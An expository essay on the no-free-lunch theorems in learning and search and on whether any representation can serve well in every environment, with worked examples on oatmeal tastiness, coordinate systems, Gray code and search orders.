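# No-free-lunch theorems and the possibility of a universal representation

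## What it means for a representation to work in an environment

The no-free-lunch theorems are impossibility results about learning and search that David Wolpert, Cullen Schaffer and William Macready published in the 1990s. Roughly, no method of learning or searching beats another when every logically possible environment counts equally. Some people have concluded that the theorems also rule out a representation that serves well whatever the world is like. A representation here is the internal code into which an animal, a person or a program turns information from outside. Whether the theorems rule out such a representation depends a good deal on what "serves well" and "whatever the world is like" mean.

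### Environments, learners and bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the theorems with an example about oatmeal. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Someone wants to know which kinds taste good. Suppose these three features determine whether a bowl tastes good. Then each way of labeling all eight kinds as good or bad describes one possible oatmeal world, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such worlds.

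Each list is an *environment*, one way the world could be for a learner. Other problems need other kinds of environment. If two identical bowls can differ in taste, the environment is a probability distribution over bowls and verdicts. If the task is only to predict from previous days whether tomorrow's bowl will be tasty, the environment is a sequence of observations. An *environment class* is a set of environments, weighted or unweighted, over which someone judges a method. All 256 lists form one class, and the 16 lists on which smell makes no difference form a smaller one.

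A *learner* is a rule that takes observed cases and returns predictions for other cases. This includes rules that extend past patterns, rules that predict the opposite, and even a rule that returns "tasty" whatever the data. When a learner receives six of the eight bowls with their verdicts, two entries of the list remain open, so four environments are still possible, and all four agree on everything observed. If the learner still returns definite verdicts on the last two bowls, something besides the data must have helped determine them. This is its *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads a learner to return one prediction rather than another when the data allow both.

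According to *Limitations*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, the most common bias is a preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Which hypothesis is simplest depends on the vocabulary used to code the data.

### One space, two codes

A *representation* is a map from raw inputs to internal codes, on which the learner or search method then operates. Map coordinates are the familiar case. Cartesian coordinates locate a place by how far east and how far north it lies of some fixed point, polar coordinates by its distance from that point and its direction. Anyone who has one pair of numbers can compute the other. (There is a small exception: as Ximera, a set of course notes from Ohio State University, points out, the fixed point itself takes any angle at all. A convention, say angle zero, repairs this.)

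Suppose a well stands at the fixed point, and a house has water exactly when it is within a kilometre of the well. A learner can only cut a single coordinate at a threshold. In polar coordinates, one cut at a distance of one kilometre separates the houses with water from those without, but no single cut does this in Cartesian coordinates. If the environment changes so that the same learner must find which of the same houses lie east of a road running north to south, one cut is enough in Cartesian coordinates, but no single cut works in polar coordinates.

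Radcliffe and Surry (1995), in *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms*, use the three-dimensional version of this example and expect polar coordinates to help in spherically symmetric problems. They add that the format in which a computer stores the points does not matter. A search method's representation consists of the components that its operations manipulate, so a program that stores eastings and northings but moves by changing distance and angle has a polar representation.

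They formally define a representation as a set of codes together with a map from the codes *onto* the objects, so that every object has at least one code. This map runs in the opposite direction to the one in the definition above. When there are exactly as many codes as objects, they call the representation *faithful*, and the direction makes no difference because the map is invertible.

### Keeping, grouping and easing

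A representation can help a learner in at least three separate ways, and much of the confusion about universal representations comes from conflating them. It can *keep* information, so that inputs requiring different predictions have different codes. It can *group* inputs by giving them similar codes, which matters because many learners extend a prediction from one input to others with similar codes. It can also *ease* learning, so that a given learner needs only a few examples to get certain predictions right.

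*Limitations* gives an example that separates these jobs, and it fits the oatmeal exactly. Suppose x = 1 means hot, y = 1 means bright and z = 1 means reeking. We can then define three new features: a is 1 when an odd number of x, y and z are 1; b is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1; and c is 1 when exactly one of y and z is 1.

| Bowl | x y z | a b c |
|---|---|---|
| cold, dull, odourless | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
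| cold, dull, reeking | 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| cold, bright, odourless | 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| cold, bright, reeking | 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 |
| hot, dull, odourless | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| hot, dull, reeking | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 |
| hot, bright, odourless | 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| hot, bright, reeking | 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 |

Every bowl has its own code in both columns, so both codes keep all the information, but they group the bowls differently. If two bowls differ only in colour, their old codes differ in one place and their new codes differ in all three. A learner that copies the verdict of the most similar bowl will therefore copy from different bowls depending on the code.

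For the third job, the learner looks for a single feature that matches every verdict so far and uses it to predict the rest. In this environment, a bowl is tasty when an odd number of the original features are 1. The learner is given two tasty bowls, one cold, dull and reeking, the other hot, dull and odourless. No single feature in the old code matches both verdicts, so the learner has no basis for a prediction. In the new code, only feature a matches both, and it correctly predicts all six remaining bowls.

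Now suppose instead that bright bowls are tasty and dull ones are not. In the old code, one example, the cold, bright, odourless bowl, is enough, because only y fits it and y is correct for all eight bowls. In the new code that bowl is written 1 1 1, so a, b and c all fit it, and each is wrong about four of the eight bowls.

Nothing in the logic of the two codes makes x, y and z the real features and a, b and c the contrived ones. Someone who started with a, b and c could equally call y contrived, because y is 1 exactly when an odd number of a, b and c are 1. *Limitations* treats this as a minor problem, on the ground that language has evolved to be useful and people usually code data in ways that make learning work. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the environments people actually meet.

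The map that leaves every input unchanged preserves all information in every environment. So if "universal" only means that no information is lost, a universal representation exists for the class of all environments and is trivial to find. But it does not help the learner, because learning from its output is the same as learning from the raw inputs, with whatever bias the learner already had. Other maps also preserve all information. For example, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to pair eight bowls with the eight three-digit codes, and every one of them does so, which means this property cannot be used to distinguish helpful representations from useless ones.

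But throwing information away sometimes helps. A code that omits smell groups the eight bowls into four pairs. In the 16 environments where smell makes no difference, a learner that has seen one bowl from each pair knows all eight verdicts. In each of the other 240, at least one pair contains a tasty bowl and a nasty one, and no learner that sees only the code can get both right.

*Representation quality* is how well a stated learner does with a representation over a stated environment class, by a stated measure. Radcliffe and Surry's definition of a "good" representation depends on the same three things. A representation is good for a set of problems if a given algorithm using it does better on average on those problems, by a given measure, than on all possible problems. They call this definition "minimalist", which fits because the algorithm only has to beat its own average over all possible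 problems.

They also found these differences in practice on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They wrote the same tours in four different codes and measured how much tour length still varied when some components of each code were held constant. A small spread means that the components contribute to the length more or less independently, which a component-by-component search can exploit. They then ran identical algorithms on the four codes, and most of the algorithms did better with the codes that had the smaller spread. This result is about tours and is only weak evidence about other classes of problems.

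### Success on average, in the worst case and in the limit

Saying that a method succeeds "over a class" leaves open how to combine its results in the different environments.

A representation can be judged across several environments by its *average* performance or by its performance in the *worst case*, the environment that suits it least. An average requires weights, and weighting every environment equally is also a choice. The two measures can disagree about which representation is better. Suppose that with one code a learner makes no errors in two environments and errs on 60% of cases in a third, while with another code it errs on 25% of cases in all three. With equal weights, the first code has the lower average error rate, 20% against 25%, but its worst-case error rate is higher, 60% against 25%.

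The worst case must be defined carefully, because in some environments no learner can do well. If a fair coin decides the taste of every bowl, no learner can predict it, and it would be odd to count that against any one of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore use a comparative version, in which a universal learner would do well in every environment where some learner does well.

The remaining standard is success *in the limit* of unlimited data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* recounts a rule that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended in 1938. If m of the n cases seen so far turned out a certain way, the rule is to posit that the long-run frequency is m/n. The world may be so disorderly that no long-run frequency exists, but if one does, the rule's estimate will provably come as close to it as anyone likes, given enough cases.

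Many other rules also pass this test. Adding to m/n any correction that shrinks to zero as n grows gives another rule that converges, although its answer after a hundred observations may be very different. Laurence BonJour and Wesley Salmon both objected that people make their inductive inferences in the short run, where Reichenbach's argument puts essentially no constraint on them. Formal learning theory, a later branch of the same programme, is an attempt to rule out more methods by also considering how quickly each one reaches the truth and how often its answer changes on the way. Its results hold relative to a given set of hypotheses and possible data sequences, so they again depend on a class of environments.

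The limit is an especially weak test for representations, because a learner that has seen all eight bowls can look up the answers using any of the 40,320 codes that keep all the information. When learning theorists want to exclude lookup, they measure *off-training-set error*, the error rate on inputs that were not in the training data.

### Hume's problem and the argument about representations

David Hume raised the underlying question in 1739. He asked what reasoning leads people to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them as past loaves have. Hume allowed only two kinds. Demonstrative reasoning establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Reasoning from experience is circular here, because it already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch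 theorems as a mathematical version of the first half of this argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following them, gives the same reading. On this reading, every learner does badly in some possible environments, so pure logic cannot guarantee that it does well. A fully sceptical conclusion would also need the second half of Hume's argument, which the theorems do not establish.

Radcliffe and Surry carried the thought over from methods to codes. Their results, they wrote, show "the futility of trying to construct universal algorithms, or universal representations". As an example they gave two ways of writing numbers in zeros and ones, ordinary binary and Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers always differ in a single digit. Neither is superior, they held, until someone names a problem domain. Set out in steps, the argument is:

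1. No method is best everywhere. For every learner there is an environment in which it does badly and some other learner does well.
2. A representation is part of a method.
3. So no representation is reliable everywhere.

The section "What the no-free-lunch theorems prove" covers whether premise 1 is true and how much of it holds without equal weights. The section "The view that real environments share enough structure for one method" covers whether a method has to work "everywhere", since it may not need to work in environments that nobody will ever encounter.

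Premise 2 seems harmless, and Radcliffe and Surry give it some support by showing that any change in a search that comes from changing the representation could also come from changing the algorithm, though the reverse fails in general. But premise 1 is about a whole method held constant across environments, and a representation is only part of a method, so someone could keep the code and change the learner. For any code that loses no information, each of the 256 oatmeal environments has some learner that gets every bowl right using that code. "The view that no representation is best in every environment" examines whether 3 still follows from 1 and 2, and "The view that a method is justified only relative to stated assumptions" discusses whether a learner should be a rule on data alone. "How narrowing the environments changes what a good representation is" and "What a fixed representation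 still cannot do in a narrower class" cover the conclusion for narrower classes of environments.

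## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Several theorems support the claim that no method is best everywhere, but they prove different things. Some compare the average performance of two methods over a class of environments, so they require weights on the environments. Others require no weights and establish only that every learner fails in some environment where another learner succeeds. Most of the proofs rest on the observation that the cases a learner has seen do not determine the unseen ones.

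### Every rule has the same record

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's smallest example is a prediction problem that lasts three days. Each morning someone guesses whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier days turned out. There are 2³ = 8 possible three-day histories. A prediction rule specifies a guess for every possible past: the empty past on day one, T or N on day two, and TT, TN, NT or NN on day three. That makes seven guesses, so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules.

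The table compares two of these rules by the number of wrong guesses each makes in each history. Both guess T on the first day. After that, one guesses the previous day's outcome and the other guesses the opposite outcome.

| History | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
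| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and the same is true of the other 126 rules. This is because, for any rule, exactly one history produces each pattern of right and wrong guesses. To produce right, wrong, right, for example, the oatmeal must match the rule's guess on day one, differ from it on day two, and match the guess the rule makes on day three given the first two days. The eight patterns therefore correspond one to one with the eight histories. Every rule is perfect in exactly one history, and if all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

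The general version, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), concerns functions from n inputs to k possible outputs. After we observe the outputs at m inputs, each of the remaining n − m inputs can still have any of the k outputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data. If we also fix the output at one unseen input, n − m − 1 inputs remain free, so k^(n−m−1) of those functions, a share of 1/k, give that output. Any guess about any unseen input is therefore right for exactly 1/k of the functions that fit the data.

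One worked example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. The function is known to send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these three observations, and they split evenly among the 19 possible outputs for 0, with about 15 quintillion for each. Most people would guess that the function sends 0 to 0, but the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9.

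Straight lines are a family of only 361 functions here, but the rival also belongs to a family of 361, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The second family looks contrived because Ebtekar and colleagues built it around the rival. Even so, the sizes of the families give no reason to think that a line that fits is less likely than the rival to fit by luck.

The original theorems of Wolpert and Schaffer also allow random labels. Each input has its own probability of being tasty, and the equal weighting now spreads these probabilities evenly between 0 and 1. The inputs can follow any distribution. Every learner then has an expected off-training-set error of exactly 1/2, however large the training set, as long as some inputs remain unseen. This is because, for any unseen input, each environment where the probability of "tasty" is p is matched by an otherwise identical one where it is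 1 − p, and the training data are equally likely in both. Schaffer called the result a conservation law for generalization performance.

The result also depends on how we measure errors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it holds when we count right and wrong answers but need not hold for other measures. Suppose a learner may answer with any number from 0 to 1, the truth is 0 or 1, and the penalty is the square of the distance between them. If all environments count equally, a learner that always answers 0 or 1 has an average penalty of 1/2 on unseen inputs. A learner that always answers 1/2 has a penalty of 1/4 every time, so it does better on average.

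### Cross-validation and its reverse

Wolpert has most emphasized what the theorem implies for *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learners. The user holds back part of the data, trains the candidates on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the part held back. *Anti-cross-validation* picks the one that does worst. Once we fix the list of candidates, each procedure is itself a learner, so the theorem applies to both. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) states that anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as the reverse, if we weight each win by its size. Wolpert adds that it is hard to produce an environment where anti-cross-validation wins.

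This seems to contradict well-known guarantees from learning theory. Suppose we test a fixed list of F prediction rules on n independent random examples and pick the rule with the fewest errors. In every environment, its expected error rate is at most √(ln F / 2n) above that of the best rule on the list. If we instead pick the rule with the most errors, its expected error rate is at most the same amount below that of the worst rule. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the bound is less than two percentage points. So picking the best performer seems clearly better than picking the worst, whatever the environment.

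Wolpert's answer is partly that such guarantees count errors on all inputs, including those in the training data. That cannot be the whole answer, because leaving out the training inputs can make almost no difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example with 40 yes-or-no features, all inputs equally likely, and fewer than a million training examples, where leaving them out changes the error rate by at most about one in a million.

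Their own explanation is that the two results agree if there is almost nothing to choose between the rules. If picking the best performer and picking the worst both lead to an expected error of 50%, and each pick is within two points of the best or worst rule on the list, then the best and the worst rule must themselves be expected to lie within about two points of 50%. That is what equal weighting brings about. Whatever 1,000 rules someone writes down in advance, nearly all the weight falls on environments where every one of them is close to useless. (Whether anyone should weight environments in this way is a separate dispute, which "The view that real environments share enough structure for one method" takes up.)

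### Search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the corresponding theorem for search. A search problem here is a function f that assigns a cost to each of finitely many points, and there are finitely many possible costs. A search method looks at the points it has visited and their costs, and on that basis picks a new point. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, and any number m of points visited, the theorem is

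Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where d is a list of m costs in the order in which the method finds them, and the sum runs over all possible functions f. Each list of costs is thus equally common under both methods. It follows that any measure of success that depends only on the list, such as the lowest cost found so far, has the same average for both.

Suppose two people are each looking for a clean bowl in three cupboards. Each cupboard may or may not contain one, so there are eight possible arrangements. The first person opens the left cupboard and then the middle one. The second opens the left cupboard and chooses the next one based on what was inside. Each finds a bowl within two tries in six of the eight arrangements, because the next cupboard opened always contains a bowl in exactly half of the arrangements that fit what the person has found so far. This is the same count as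 before, with cupboards in place of inputs.

A third person forgets and opens the left cupboard twice, and so finds a bowl in only four of the eight arrangements. The theorem is therefore false for methods that revisit points. Wolpert and Macready acknowledge that many methods in practical use do this, and they deal with it by counting only distinct points. If a method inspects all the neighbours of a point before moving to the lowest, every neighbour it inspects counts. The theorem does not cover running time or methods such as branch and bound, which use the costs of partial solutions as well as the costs of the points visited.

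If we divide the functions into any two groups, a method's total performance on one group plus its total on the other is the same for every method. A method that beats random search on one group must therefore do worse than random search on the other. For the same reason, averaged over all functions, a method that always climbs is as good at finding low points as one that always descends.

Two methods with the same average performance can still win by different margins on individual functions. One can beat the other by two points on a single function and lose to it by one point on two others. For some pairs, the first method beats the second on certain functions by a margin that the second never achieves over the first on any function. Wolpert speculates that such differences may eventually provide a reason to prefer cross-validation to its reverse.

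He also says that the uniform average was never meant to describe the world. Under any weighting, a method's expected performance is its performance on each function, multiplied by that function's weight and summed over all functions. The more weight falls on functions that suit the method, the better it does. So to claim that one search method is better than another, we need to say something about the weights.

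### A failure for every learner

Another theorem applies even if a critic refuses to put weights on environments. Suppose all inputs are equally likely to turn up and a learner sees m examples, where m is at most half the number of possible inputs. For any learner that makes yes-or-no predictions, there is a labeling of the inputs for which it has a probability of at least 1/7 of ending up with an error rate of at least 1/8. Another learner, which returns the correct labeling whatever the data, makes no errors in that environment.

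Harvey (2018) gives a one-page proof in the lecture notes *Machine Learning Theory*. A fair coin toss determines the label of each input. The learner has seen at most half the inputs, so the next input is new to it with probability at least 1/2. On a new input, its guess is wrong with probability 1/2, because the coin toss for that input is independent of the data. Averaged over the coin tosses and the choice of examples, its error rate is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Because this is an average over labelings, at least one labeling must give an expected error of 1/4 or more, and that labeling is the bad environment.

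An expected error rate of 1/4 could still come from a few samples with very high error rates, so the proof also needs a lower bound on how often the error rate is large. Let p be the probability that the error rate is at least 1/8. The error rate is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in all others, so 1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8, which gives p ≥ 1/7.

These constants apply when the learner sees half the inputs. With ten times as many inputs as examples, at least nine-tenths of the inputs are new, and by the same argument some labeling gives an expected error of at least 45%. There is also little reason to doubt the proof. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised the version in Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook for the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of computer-checkable proofs.

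The proof uses the coin tosses, which resemble the uniform average, only to find one bad environment. Someone who thinks the uniform average absurd must therefore still accept the conclusion. But this conclusion is weaker than the one about the uniform average. It allows one learner to be better than another in almost every environment, as long as each has at least one where it fails and some other learner succeeds.

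The theorem also depends on which environments are in the class. The proof requires the class to contain every labeling of some set of inputs at least twice as large as the training set. Otherwise, the coins might produce a labeling outside the class. In the 16 oatmeal environments where smell makes no difference, for example, the labels of four well-chosen bowls determine the rest. More generally, Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that it is easy to construct artificial learning problems for which a universal learner exists, but they claim that none exists for most of the standard problems that learning theorists study.

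### Sequences without end

So far the learner has had only finitely many inputs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam considered a learner that predicts an endless sequence of zeros and ones. Sterkenburg writes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam was arguing in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which Putnam thought aimed at an "optimum" or "universal" learning machine.

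For any computer program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit, there is a sequence on which every prediction is wrong. Its first digit is the opposite of the program's first prediction, and each later digit is the opposite of what the program predicts after reading the digits before it. Yet the sequence is perfectly regular, in the sense that a computer can generate it by following this rule. This is a *diagonal argument*, named after similar constructions in mathematics that change every entry on the diagonal of a table.

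A program that fails to predict one sequence is easy to improve. The new program predicts that sequence until the data depart from it, then copies the old program. It is never wrong about that sequence, and on every other sequence it eventually makes the same predictions as the old program. But the method used to construct that sequence also produces one that the new program fails to predict. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

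Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, turned this into a group of theorems that use no weights. In the simplest, a rule succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. After the rule's last mistake, the sequence continues as the rule predicts, so the rule and the digits up to that point determine the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite strings of digits, meaning that we could put them all in a numbered list. Each rule therefore succeeds on only countably many sequences, while the set of all sequences is uncountable and so larger. Every rule also has what Belot calls an *evil twin*, which always predicts the opposite and succeeds on none of the same sequences.

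The improved program succeeds wherever the old one does and on at least one more sequence, so it is strictly better, though not the best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this goes against the statement that all learners are equivalent. There is no formal contradiction, because if fair coin tosses generate the digits, any countable set of sequences has probability zero. Succeeding on one more sequence, or even countably many, therefore doesn't change an average weighted by those probabilities.

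Belot also considers a looser standard, under which a rule can succeed even if it never stops making mistakes, as long as they become vanishingly rare. The rule that always predicts 1 then succeeds on every sequence with no zeros outside positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each of these positions can hold either a 0 or a 1, so there are uncountably many such sequences. Counting therefore no longer shows that failure is more common than success.

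Belot therefore uses a topological notion of size. Topologists treat a *meagre* set as negligible, and he explains the idea with a game. Two players build an endless sequence by taking turns to add digits, as many as they like each time. The first player tries to get the sequence into a certain set, and the second tries to keep it out. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always wins.

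Here the set contains the sequences on which a given rule succeeds by the looser standard. The second player can win by doubling the number of digits at each turn, making each new digit the opposite of what the rule predicts. After each of these turns, the rule has been wrong about at least half of all the digits so far, so its mistakes do not become rare in the long run. Success is therefore negligible in this sense for every rule, even by the looser standard.

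A universal learner exists for the class of computable sequences, those that a computer could generate. There are only countably many of them, because there are only countably many programs, so we can put them in a numbered list. A rule can then always predict according to the first sequence on the list that fits the data so far. If the true sequence is number 500, the rule makes at most 499 mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least one earlier candidate. The existence of such a learner also follows from one of Belot's propositions.

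But no computer can run this rule, because Putnam's construction would then yield a computable sequence on which it is always wrong. So if the learner must also be computable, there is again no best one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that combines the predictions of all possible computer programs, giving shorter programs more weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents this proposal as an attempt to meet two plausible computability requirements on a universal predictor, and uses a generalised form of Putnam's argument to show that the attempt fails.

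### Past tasks and the next one

People usually approach a problem with experience of similar ones, and it seems natural to say that this experience taught them which bias to use. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a corollary of their counting result that applies to this reply.

Suppose there are N tasks in a row, each with its own function from n inputs to k outputs. Suppose also, in the learner's favor, that it sees the complete function at the end of each task. There are k^n possible functions, and the series of tasks is itself a function that assigns one of them to each of the N positions. So the earlier count applies again, with N in place of n and k^n in place of k. After m tasks, k^((N−m)n) continuations are possible, and each of the k^n candidates for the next task appears in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them.

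Suppose a traveller visits ten inns and learns at each one which of eight kinds of oatmeal taste good there. At the first nine inns, the bright kinds were tasty and the dull kinds were not. All 256 combinations of tasty and not tasty are still possible at the tenth inn, including the one in which only the dull kinds are tasty. If every possible sequence of ten combinations has equal weight, the results from the first nine inns don't help the traveller predict which kinds will be tasty at the tenth.

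The same paper applies this to evolution with a toy model. In an infinite population, each creature has a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that return it unchanged survive. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained all functions in equal proportion, then on a fourth day with a new number only one survivor in 19 will live. This is the same as chance, so three days of selection haven't made the survivors any better at new numbers. For selection to help, some functions must have been more common than others at the start.

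Wolpert gives an example with two professors who design search methods. One rule predicts that the professor who did better on most past problems will do better on the next one, and another rule predicts the opposite. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two rules do equally well.

If we knew that tasks were independent draws from one fixed distribution, we could learn a great deal from past tasks, because their frequencies would converge as the series grew. But this assumes something about future tasks that completed tasks alone cannot establish. The corollary also covers a representation learned from earlier tasks, since the representation is then part of the rule that maps those tasks to a prediction about the next one.

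### What enough data can do

None of these theorems prevents a learner from *eventually* doing well in every environment, provided the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For each distribution there is a lowest possible error rate, which someone who knew the distribution could achieve by always giving the more probable answer. A learner is *universally consistent* if its error rate approaches this minimum as the data grow, whatever the distribution. According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), nobody knew whether such a learner exists until Charles Stone proved in 1977 that one of the simplest learners can be universally consistent.

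That learner is the *nearest-neighbour* rule, which predicts the majority label among the k examples most similar to a new input. The rule needs more than one neighbour. Suppose that 90% of bowls are tasty, whatever they look like. Always answering "tasty" is wrong 10% of the time, and no learner can do better. A rule that copies the single nearest example is wrong whenever only one of the new bowl and its nearest example is tasty, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. More data do not help, because the rule still copies one example at a time.

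With 100 neighbours the majority is hardly ever misleading, but any fixed number leaves some error of this kind in some environments. Stone's solution was to let k grow with the number of examples n, but slowly enough that k/n shrinks to zero. As n grows, the majority becomes more reliable, and the neighbours become more similar to the new input because they are a shrinking share of the data. Under these two conditions, the rule is universally consistent if each input is described by a fixed, finite number of measurements.

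Stone's theorem is compatible with the worst-case theorem because it fixes the environment first and then lets the number of examples grow. The worst-case theorem fixes the number of examples first and then finds an environment where the learner does badly with that many. The learner does well in each environment after enough examples, but no single number of examples is enough for all environments.

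Luc Devroye showed in 1982 that a learner's error can fall arbitrarily slowly as it sees more data. For any learner and any sequence of error rates that starts low enough and falls to zero, there is a distribution for which a perfect rule exists, but the learner's expected error is at least the corresponding rate at every sample size.

The reason is close to Harvey's proof. Suppose there are a million equally common kinds of bowl and that a separate coin toss has fixed the taste of each kind. After 1,000 examples, a learner has met at most 1,000 kinds, so its expected error is at least 49.95%. With infinitely many kinds, some of them extremely rare, the chance that the next bowl is of an unfamiliar kind can fall as slowly as we like. (It takes more work to find a single labeling that is bad at every sample size.)

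Stone's theorem holds for every distribution, so it still holds if we first translate the inputs into a new code, as long as the code is also a list of numbers of fixed, finite length and keeps all the information. The translation may completely change which inputs are neighbours, but the error rate approaches the same minimum. The code does affect how many examples this takes, and by Devroye's result no code gives an upper limit on that number that holds for every distribution.

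## The view that no representation is best in every environment

The code affects how many examples a learner needs. On the view in this section, nobody can say which code requires the fewest without first naming the environments, because a code's gains in some environments are offset by losses in others. The first section argued for this in three steps, going from whole methods to the codes inside them. The case is stronger than that argument because several results are about codes directly.

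### Every coding of four points

In Radcliffe and Surry's set-up, a search method works only with codes and their scores, not with the objects the codes represent. Suppose there are four objects, one of them the best, and four codes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are 4! = 24 ways to match codes to objects, and in six of them the best object has the code 00. A method that starts at 00 therefore finds the best object on its first try in those six codings, and a method that starts at 11 does so in six others.

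The theorem extends this from the first try to the whole search. On a single search problem, a method that never tries a code twice visits the objects in a different order under each coding. The method always starts with the same code, so two orders can match only if that code belongs to the same object under both codings. The method then gets the same cost and picks the same second code, which must also belong to the same object, and so on until the codes run out. By then the two codings agree about every code, so they are identical.

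For any method that never repeats a code, each of the 24 possible orders occurs under exactly one of the 24 codings. Averaged over all the codings, all such methods, including working through the codes from a list, therefore do equally well by any measure that depends only on the costs they find.

In this argument, the search problem is fixed and the average is over codes. So even on a known problem, it makes no sense to call a method good or bad without specifying the code it works on. Radcliffe and Surry derive Wolpert and Macready's theorem as a corollary by treating the assignment of objective values to points as another map of the same kind.

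To compare two representations, we keep the method fixed and vary the problem. If each representation has exactly as many codes as there are objects, each way of assigning scores to objects corresponds to a different way of assigning scores to codes, and every possible assignment occurs once. Both representations therefore give the method the same set of assignments, so its average performance is the same with either.

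The tie no longer holds if some objects have more than one code, because a method that never repeats a code can still visit the same object twice and waste a try. Radcliffe and Surry also mention some powerful codes that the theorem doesn't cover, where each code is only a hint from which a local search builds a solution. Many poor solutions then have no code. But part of the search now happens when the code is turned into a solution, so this hardly counts as using a better code with the same method.

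### Binary and Gray code

Radcliffe and Surry give ordinary binary and Gray code as an example of codes that tie. The numbers from 0 to 3 are enough to show how.

| Number | Binary | Gray |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |

Suppose a search tries to minimize a function of the numbers 0 to 3, each encoded in two bits. It changes one bit at a time, moves whenever this lowers the function's value, and stops when neither change does. It can get stuck at the wrong number only if the two numbers with the lowest values differ in both bits. In standard binary, the pairs that differ in both bits are 0 and 3, and 1 and 2. In Gray code, they are 0 and 2, and 1 and 3.

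If the numbers 0 to 3 have scores of 2, 0, 1 and 3, a search for the lowest score that flips one bit at a time and starts at the number 2 gets stuck there in binary but moves on to 1 in Gray code. If the scores are 0, 2, 1 and 3, the same search gets stuck in Gray code but moves on to 0 in binary. Four different scores can come in 24 orders, and each of the six pairs of numbers has the two lowest scores in four of them. A code has a trap when the two numbers in that pair differ in both bits. Each code has two such pairs, so each has a trap in exactly eight orders.

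Gray code has no trap when the costs fall steadily to a single low point and then rise steadily. Many people would call this the more natural kind of problem, but all 24 orders count equally here. This is what Radcliffe and Surry meant when they called universal representations futile. They suggested that, instead of refining codes on a small fixed set of test problems, researchers should specify a class of problems, tune the code on a few random members, and compare results on other random members.

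Counting wins instead of averaging does not always identify a best code, as an example from Radcliffe and Surry shows. They compare three search methods, but each visits three points in a fixed order, so we can equally treat them as one method with three codes. Suppose someone looks for a clean bowl by opening cupboards 1, 2 and 3 in turn, but households number their cupboards differently. The search goes left, middle, right in one household, middle, right, left in a second, and right, left, middle in a third.

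As in the earlier cupboard example, there are eight arrangements. An arrangement with no clean bowl counts as one try, since the first cupboard is then as good as any. Every numbering takes 1.5 tries on average. But the second household's numbering beats the first's in three arrangements and loses in two. The third beats the second by the same score, and the first beats the third. So majority voting among environments can produce a cycle with no overall winner.

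### Codes that merge inputs

So far each object has had its own code, but many useful codes discard information. Suppose there are four inputs, a, b, c and d, and a code gives a and b one symbol and c and d another. A learner using this code must give the same answer for a and b, and the same answer for c and d. Assume it has unlimited data and always gives the best answers the code allows. An environment here is one of the 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the inputs yes or no.

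There are three ways to merge four inputs in pairs. The table shows how many of the four answers are wrong with each.

| Labeling | Number of labelings | ab, cd | ac, bd | ad, bc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One differs from the other three | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a and b against c and d | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a and c against b and d | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a and d against b and c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

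Each code expresses four labelings perfectly, eight with one error and four with two, so each averages one error per labeling. On ten of the sixteen labelings, all three codes make the same number of errors. On the other six, one code is perfect and the other two get half the answers wrong. The codes therefore perform equally well on average but very differently in some environments.

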